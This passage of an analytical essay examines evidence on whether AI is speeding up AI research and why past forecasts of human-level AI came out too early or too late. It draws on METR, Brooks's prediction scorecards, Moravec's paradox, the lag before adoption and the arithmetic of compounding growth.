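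- Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated that the same doubling requires researchers to be about ten times as fast. Her figure is higher partly because new ideas get harder to find as research speeds up, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the faster pace.

If Cotra is right, AI has already taken over much more of the work than Kwa's calculation suggests.

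A change in how models are trained, rather than AI speeding up its own development, might explain the acceleration. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), the blogger points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length. AI agents were then too weak to have been the cause. Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 looks similar and may have come from the same change in training, made later. METR accepts that other factors probably influenced the start of the acceleration, but thinks AI is the main reason it has lasted. More data could help separate the two explanations, because a change in training would raise the pace once, while AI that improves its own development should keep raising it.

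By contrast, the technology news site Decrypt reported in October that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. At the end of November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Companies may also differ in how well they use AI, so a doubling at Anthropic would be compatible with little change at Google.

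*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark trends with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, METR's trend implied task lengths 33 times those on real work at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. A model rated at eight hours would manage real tasks of about a quarter of an hour. METR warns that its tasks are tidier than real work, which usually involves other people and goals that a computer can't score. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal task length grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend predicted. This matters more for the forecasts, because overestimating task lengths by a constant factor would not change how fast they double.

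Direct tests of AI's research ability are also evidence against an early date. Epoch AI's *Can AI Automate AI R&D Yet?*, published in October, tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. In METR's November update, models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

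These failures are consistent with METR's estimate for Anthropic, because AI can double the pace of research by writing code and running experiments while people choose what to investigate. A superhuman AI researcher would have to make those choices too, and AI is weakest at them in the tests. So the evidence for a large speed-up today is considerably better than the evidence that AI will replace all human researchers in 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026), who largely shares the group's concerns, puts the chance of that happening at somewhat under 50%.

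### From AI research to every task

A superhuman AI researcher would still fall far short of HLMI, which also covers all other work, including manual work. The AI Futures Project expects automated research to lead quickly to AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental work. Its members give such AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. The 2025 description of their model calls the model's translation from research ability to general ability "very rough".

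Davidson (2026) accepts in *Updates from METR report* that AI will probably automate AI research sooner than he had thought. He is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating, because a shortage of chips for experiments could still hold it back and some new methods may only work in larger training runs. The doubling at Anthropic is evidence against the view that chips already prevent any large speed-up, but it is not evidence against a later limit.

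Automating physical work adds a further step, because an AI that designed better robots would still have to build and test them. The group's model of AI research leaves out the automation of factories and the wider economy. Suppose that developing a robot electrician would take people ten years, half of it spent on design and software and half on making parts and testing them in real houses. If AI did the first half ten times as fast and left the second unchanged, the project would still take five and a half years. Running many trials at once or using accurate simulations could shorten it. To replace electricians, the robot would also have to cost less than their wages.

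Davidson is more optimistic about this step than about unlimited software progress. With Rose Hadshar, he argued in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that AI could first direct human workers and then run factories in which robots build more robots. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan are more doubtful, arguing in *The Missing Quadrant in Responses to AI* (2026) that people and organizations will determine how quickly AI changes the world more than its abilities will. Their argument is mainly about adoption, which HLMI doesn't require, but it matters for HLMI to the extent that engineers need access to building sites, hospitals and homes to develop machines that can do the work there.

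## Why forecasts have come out too early or too late

Forecasts have been both too early and too late, often within a few years of each other, and no single bias explains both errors. Elon Musk promised a million robotaxis for 2020, and Tesla still does not have them. In 2026 AI solved a famous mathematical problem, about 28 years before the median date researchers gave in a December 2024 survey.

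In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (MIT Technology Review, 2017), the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who once directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the maker of the Roomba, listed seven common mistakes. The first is known as Amara's law, after the futurist Roy Amara: people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Brooks asks how long the long run is, but the law doesn't specify, so a forecaster can't use it to judge whether 2040 is too early or too late. More specific causes are therefore more useful.

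### The first-step fallacy

The first-step fallacy is the assumption that more of the same work that produced an early success will reach the final goal. Dreyfus credited the idea to Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had seen people make this mistake in early machine translation.

Researchers usually solve the easy problems first, so the share of problems they have solved overstates the share of the work they have done. Suppose a team faces 100 problems and solves 80 in the first year. At that pace, the remaining 20 would take three months, but if each one takes a year, they will take two decades. Respondents to the 2016 survey could have made the same mistake when asked how much of the distance to human-level ability a field had covered.

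In 1965 Dreyfus compared AI researchers with alchemists, who had distilled mercury from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold, which no chemical process can do. He thought intelligent activities also differed in kind, so success in formal logic was no evidence of progress toward understanding English.

Brooks says people also expect too much of a program when they assume it understands what a person doing the same task would understand. A person who says that a photo shows people playing Frisbee can also say roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether anyone can eat one. The image-labeling programs of 2017 could label the photo but couldn't answer those questions. People had earlier made the same mistake about chess programs.

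Language models are the best reason not to rely on this argument. The fluent paragraphs GPT-3 wrote in 2020 turned out to be a real first step. Larger models, more data and further training produced systems that can write software, prove theorems and answer the Frisbee questions. Dreyfus had listed translating ordinary language among the activities that no digital computer could be programmed to do. Forecasters can therefore conclude little from an early success alone. They have to judge whether the remaining problems resemble the ones already solved, which is hard to know before anyone has solved them.

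### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was "comparatively easy" to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution has been refining perception and movement in animals for hundreds of millions of years, far longer than abstract reasoning, so these skills feel effortless to people even though they are hard to reproduce in machines.

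Someone who ranks tasks by how hard people find them will expect capable robots too early. The researchers surveyed in 2023 expected machines to be able to wire a new house five years before they could prove publishable theorems, but machines proved such theorems first.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, disputes the paradox in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. He argues that nobody has tested it, that it reflects which problems AI researchers find worth working on, and that it can't predict which problems will be hard. *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic* suggests that people remember the surprising cases. Single-digit arithmetic is easy for both people and computers, and predicting how proteins fold is hard for both, but nobody finds these examples striking.

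The 2016 survey is a small test that avoids this problem, because Grace and colleagues chose the tasks before anyone knew the outcomes. Of the three tasks that needed a robot, laundry and LEGO came later than forecast and the 5-kilometer race came earlier. This result fits the paradox only weakly, and three tasks are too few to establish a rule.

The paradox also gives no dates, and engineers may find a way around a skill instead of reproducing it. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reports very slow progress over eight years on robot hands with fingers. In that time, suction grippers became much better at picking objects from jumbled piles. HLMI doesn't require machines to do the work with hands.

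### Rare cases

A machine can handle ordinary situations long before it can handle the unusual ones that determine whether people can rely on it. Brooks describes an example from December 20, 2025, when a power outage shut off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked intersections.

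Any one of those cars would have had little trouble on a normal day, when the staff could have answered quickly. The failure appeared only when hundreds of cars needed help at once, so no test drive with one car would have revealed it.

Rare failures are also hard to measure. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake once every million miles on average. It has about a 90% chance (e^(−0.1)) of completing a 100,000-mile trial without one, so a clean trial is almost no evidence that the true rate is lower. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million miles, a company needs about three million miles without a dangerous mistake, since e^(−3) is about 5%.

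This helps explain why impressive demonstrations led to dates that were too early. Brooks keeps a list of 20 predictions that executives made about self-driving cars, mostly around 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true. His standard is strict, and he does not regard a car that can call on remote staff as fully self-driving.

Rare cases matter much less in mathematics than in driving. If an AI produces 99 bad proofs and one good one, a proof-checking program can discard the 99, but a taxi can't undo a crash. This difference may explain more of the gap between AI's progress in mathematics and in driving than Moravec's paradox does, and it applies to mental work too. A system that gives medical advice over the telephone needs no body, but nobody can check its answers as easily as a proof.

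### Ability and adoption

Some forecasters estimate when a machine will be able to do a job and then treat that as the date when it will change the economy. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks estimates that a research idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, that even software typically needs another 20 years or more to spread widely, and that reshaping the economy takes more than 50 years of large-scale use. The operating system Linux, for example, dates from 1991, but Microsoft adopted it only in 2012. A burst of activity often comes between the demonstration and wide use, with a major improvement every six months or so, and people wrongly expect the later stages to move at that speed.

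Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) made a similar argument in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed at which people and organizations change will limit its effects more than its abilities will. AI may find new drugs faster, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They also consider how such delays might be shortened, asking whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing and how regulators might change their procedures.

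The delay between invention and adoption can be especially long where mistakes are dangerous. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 paper by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that it lasts decades in such fields. One of its examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

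Radiology supports this view, since hospitals employed more radiologists even as software matched them on some scans. Sales of AI are evidence against it. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at around $65 billion. Customers bought AI faster than even an aggressive scenario assumed, although the effects on GDP and employment are still small.

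HLMI depends only on what machines could do, so slow adoption is no reason to expect it later. But someone who sees offices working much as before may conclude that AI has barely improved and give a date for HLMI that is too late.

Kapoor and colleagues also see a widening gap between AI's ability on tasks that a computer can check and its ability on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. If that gap persists, scores on checkable tests will make HLMI seem closer than it is.

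### Incentives to promise

A founder who promises a product soon can raise money now, and often loses little if it is late. Brooks accuses promoters of manipulating capital markets in this way. He cites the head of a humanoid robot company who said such robots would be in 10% of US households by 2030, although no technology has ever spread nearly that fast. Brooks says many Tesla customers also paid for a promise, buying software in advance because they expected to be able to use their cars as driverless taxis.

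Competition for investment may also push public forecasts too early, even when founders give honest estimates. If ten founders estimate when a robot will be ready, the one with the earliest date has an advantage in raising money, so the public hears that date most often.

Incentives can't be the whole explanation. The heads of AI companies had a reason to exaggerate, but Todd found their recent forecasts only slightly too optimistic, and closer than those of superforecasters. They had the advantage of knowing what their laboratories were about to release. Brooks also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report from December 2025 in which founders of humanoid robot companies played down their own products, saying that the machines were not yet ready for most useful work. Brooks has a commercial interest too, since his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots.

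Personal hopes could have the same effect as money, but the evidence for the Maes-Garreau law, the best-known claim of this kind, is poor.

### Brooks's own forecasts

Brooks published a list of dated predictions on January 1, 2018, and promised to grade them every year until 2050. In many of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year. He finds that his predictions have held up well and that he was, if anything, a little too optimistic, although many readers in 2018 thought him very pessimistic. For example, he predicted that electric cars would not make up 30% of US car sales before 2027, and in 2025 their share was below 8.5%. He also predicted that no laboratory would demonstrate a robot that could get around almost any US home, with its steps and clutter, before 2026. Brooks reports in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that nobody had done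 so as of July 2026.

Some of his forecasts have proved too cautious. He predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pickup and drop-off points before 2032. At the start of 2025, he wrote that Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt like such a service, "8 years earlier than I predicted". He does not count the prediction as a miss, because the cars get help from remote staff and don't always stop where the passenger wants.

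That defense is hard to reconcile with how he grades another prediction, that 50 of the 100 largest US cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028. In July 2026 he agreed to count services like Waymo's toward the 50. Under the same rule, his 2032 date was about eight years too late, ignoring the limits on where the cars stop.

Brooks's 2017 essay called the success of deep learning "an isolated event". Four months earlier, researchers at Google had published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Brooks did better in January 2018, when he predicted that the next big thing in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027 and said that papers about it already existed. He admits that he had no idea it would be language models.

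His predictions take the form "no earlier than," so they are wrong only if the event comes early. A prediction still counts as correct if the event comes a century late or never. His record therefore shows that events have rarely happened before the dates he gave, but not that he can tell when they will happen.

### Growth that compounds

Forecasters also give dates that are too late when they project compounding growth as a straight line. Todd made a version of this mistake with benchmark scores in 2025. He had not fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% can be as large a step as going from 10% to 20%.

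Log-odds make the comparison exact. For a score p, written as a fraction, they are

ln(p / (1 − p)).

| Rise in score | Gain in percentage points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 0.81 |
| 10% to 12% | 2 | 0.20 |

On this scale, the first two gains are similar in size, and the third is far smaller. The scale suits tests whose problems vary in difficulty. A weak model solves only the few easiest problems, so its score rises slowly at first. The score rises fastest as the model begins to solve the many problems of medium difficulty, then more slowly once only the hardest are left.

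Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. A forecast that adds two percentage points every six months puts the score at 18% four years after the start, while one that adds 0.71 to the log-odds every six months puts it at 86%.

Steady progress in log-odds is only an assumption, though. On the MATH benchmark from Steinhardt's contest, the best score gained 2.6 in log-odds in the roughly ten months to June 2022, but only 0.8 in the following year. Extending the earlier pace would have given a forecast of over 90% for June 2023, but the actual score was 69.6%.

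The rate of compounding matters as much as recognizing it. METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons double went from about seven months in March 2025 to 3.6 months in November 2026. Over two years, the two rates give

2^(24/7) = 11-fold growth and 2^(24/3.6) = 102-fold growth.

Starting from one hour, the slower rate leads to tasks of 11 hours and the faster one to tasks of about 100 hours. Extending the first doubling in a straight line would give only 4.4 hours at the slower rate and 7.7 at the faster one.

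Brooks warns of the opposite mistake, assuming that exponential growth will continue, which he calls "exponentialism". His example is the storage on an iPod costing up to $400, which grew from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007. If storage had kept doubling every year, an iPod would have held about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the best iPhone that year had 256. Growth had stopped once the device could hold anyone's music, apps, photos and videos.

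Growth can end because of a physical limit or because nobody wants more of something, as happened with the iPod. Judging by AI companies' revenue, demand for more capable AI has not run out, but shortages of chips or electricity could still slow progress.

### Growth in spending on compute

A forecast based only on the falling price of computing can come out too late, because someone may spend far more than it assumes. Moravec asked when $1,000 would buy as much computing as the brain performs. A company with $1 billion can buy a million times as much in the same year. A millionfold increase is about 20 doublings, so at a doubling time of 18 months, the company can match the brain about 30 years before a $1,000 computer does.

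Moravec limited the machine's cost to $1,000, which kept it cheaper than a person. Brooks puts the cost of training new language models in the billions of dollars, but a company can train a model once and run many copies of it. If a million customers share a training cost of $1 billion, each pays $1,000, plus the cost of running the model.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model allowed for growing budgets, but the date it gave still seems to have been too late, mainly because algorithms improved faster than she assumed. More recent forecasters have underestimated AI companies' revenue, which helps pay for chips. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, participants in a survey of forecasts for 2025 expected only about half of what the leading AI companies went on to earn.

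Bigger training runs don't explain all of the recent surprises, though. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in February 2026 that no leading company had used much more computing power for a single run than OpenAI had for GPT-4.5, released a year earlier. They were very unsure because companies publish so little. If they were right, AI improved quickly in 2025 without a much larger training run.

### Expecting a return to normal

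Unusually fast progress often slows down, so a careful forecaster may expect it to return toward its longer-run average. This is sensible when the fast period was partly luck. Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between that trend and the earlier, slower one. On LiveCodeBench Pro, the test of difficult programming problems, he predicted 23% for the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% a year earlier.

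When growth compounds, a forecast that assumes a doubling time halfway between those of a slow trend and a fast one ends up much closer to the slow trend. For example, the midpoint between doubling times of 7 and 3.6 months is 5.3 months, which gives 23-fold growth in two years. That is about twice the growth under the slow trend but less than a quarter of the growth under the fast one.

Some forecasts would have been more accurate if they had assumed that progress would slow. Forecasters in the 2025 survey expected AI to score 88% on SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing software problems, by the end of the year, but it scored 81%. The LEAP experts' time-horizon forecasts imply a sharp slowdown after 2026, which has yet to be tested.

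A broader version of this habit is to start by assuming that little will change. In the 2022 tournament, this assumption helped superforecasters' forecasts on hydrogen and carbon capture but hurt their forecasts on AI benchmarks. Brooks reasons similarly about adoption. When a reader of his article on time scales suggested that generative AI might spread in ten years instead of 20 to 50, he replied that people had made the "this time is different" mistake with every technology he had discussed.

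Most technologies have taken decades to spread, so Brooks's assumption that AI will also spread slowly is a reasonable starting point. But someone who always expects slow change will miss any real exception. The assumption has worked for GDP and employment, which change slowly in most years, but it works poorly as a starting point for a quantity that has been doubling every few months.

### Definitions, feedback and memory

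Vague definitions can push a forecast date in either direction. Brooks uses Marvin Minsky's term "suitcase words" for words with many meanings, such as "learning". A reader who hears that a machine has learned to play Go may assume it could cope with a small change in the rules, as a human learner could, and so expect too much of it.

Definitions can also change after a forecast is made. "Flying car" used to mean a vehicle that could both drive and fly, but companies now use it for electric helicopters that can't move on the ground. Brooks grades some predictions as "hemming and hawing" when something looks like the predicted event but differs from what people had expected. This makes the ambiguity explicit, but the forecaster still decides the grade. In the surveys of AI researchers, answers varied even when the definition stayed the same. Asking for years instead of probabilities brought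 the HLMI date 17 years closer.

Forecasters also get little feedback. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained and can adjust, while someone who forecasts HLMI for 2060 may never find out whether they were right. Todd's experience suggests that feedback helps. Within months of making his benchmark forecasts, he could see that they were too low, and he says he had corrected his two main mistakes by the end of 2025 and was more accurate afterward. But he could learn this quickly only because benchmarks produce results quickly, and forecasters can't get the same practice with HLMI.

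People remember and repeat the most striking failures, which also distorts the record. Brooks (1988) gave two examples of inflated hopes in a magazine column, *AI: Great Expectations*. In 1949 the computing pioneer Edmund Berkeley imagined machines working as stenographers, translators and psychiatrists. In 1962, according to the column, a Stanford professor predicted that computer programming would be obsolete by 1963 because people would talk to neural networks in English.

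Brooks reread the column in 2025. By then, machines did the first two of Berkeley's three jobs, and people were asking neural networks to write programs for them. He also reread the paper by the professor, Bernard Widrow, and quoted the passage he thought he had been referring to. It describes a computer that people would teach with examples instead of programming, using "the language of men". Brooks had taken this to mean English, and had thought the passage described the small machine Widrow planned for the following year. He admitted that he had overstated Widrow's claims, but he still thinks they were far too bold for their time.

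Remembering past forecasts selectively can bias new ones. In the 2022 tournament, participants who expected advanced AI late pointed to 75 years of failed optimistic predictions. People who remember the *Life* magazine quotation that Minsky denied, but forget the 1972 poll, whose median answer was 50 years, will think that record is worse than it was and choose dates that are too late. Someone who remembers only the surprises of 2026 could choose a date that is too early.

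### Before and after 2012

In 2012 a deep neural network beat older methods at labeling images, which set off the current period of AI research. It is tempting to divide the record there and say that forecasts were too early before 2012 and too late afterward. Simon's chess champion and the recent mathematics forecasts fit this summary, but both periods have exceptions:

| Forecast | Outcome | Error |
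|---|---|---|
| **Before 2012** | | |
| Dreyfus, 1965: no digital computer can translate ordinary language | GPT-4 level with junior professionals by 2024 | Too pessimistic |
| AGI conference, 2009: 50% chance of passing the Turing test by 2040 | Passed in five-minute conversations by 2025 | Too late |
| **After 2012** | | |
| Ford, 2016: car without a steering wheel carries passengers by 2021 | Zoox did it in 2025 | Too early |
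| Researchers, 2016: 50% chance of robots folding laundry like a store employee by 2022 | Still far slower in October 2022 | Too early |
| Metaculus, 2023: 50% chance of "weakly general AI" by January 2026 | Question still open in July 2026 | Too early |
| Forecasters, 2025: 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year | 81% | Too early |

Part of the apparent change after 2012 comes from who was making the forecasts. Most of the well-known predictions from before 2012 are public statements by enthusiasts, while many of the later ones come from surveys and contests. Such statements have often been too early in both periods, from Simon in 1957 to Musk in 2019. The 1972 poll, the best early survey, gave a median of 2022, which was at most a few years too early on a generous definition of human-level AI. On a stricter definition, it is already about four years too early, and the error is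 still growing.

Grouping recent forecasts by subject explains their errors better than grouping all forecasts by date. Since 2012, forecasts about mathematics and language models have more often been too late, while those about cars, skilled robot work and jobs have more often been too early. But a humanoid robot ran fast enough to beat the best human runners about two years before the date the survey had forecast, and AI companies' revenue, which depends on adoption, has grown faster than most forecasters expected.
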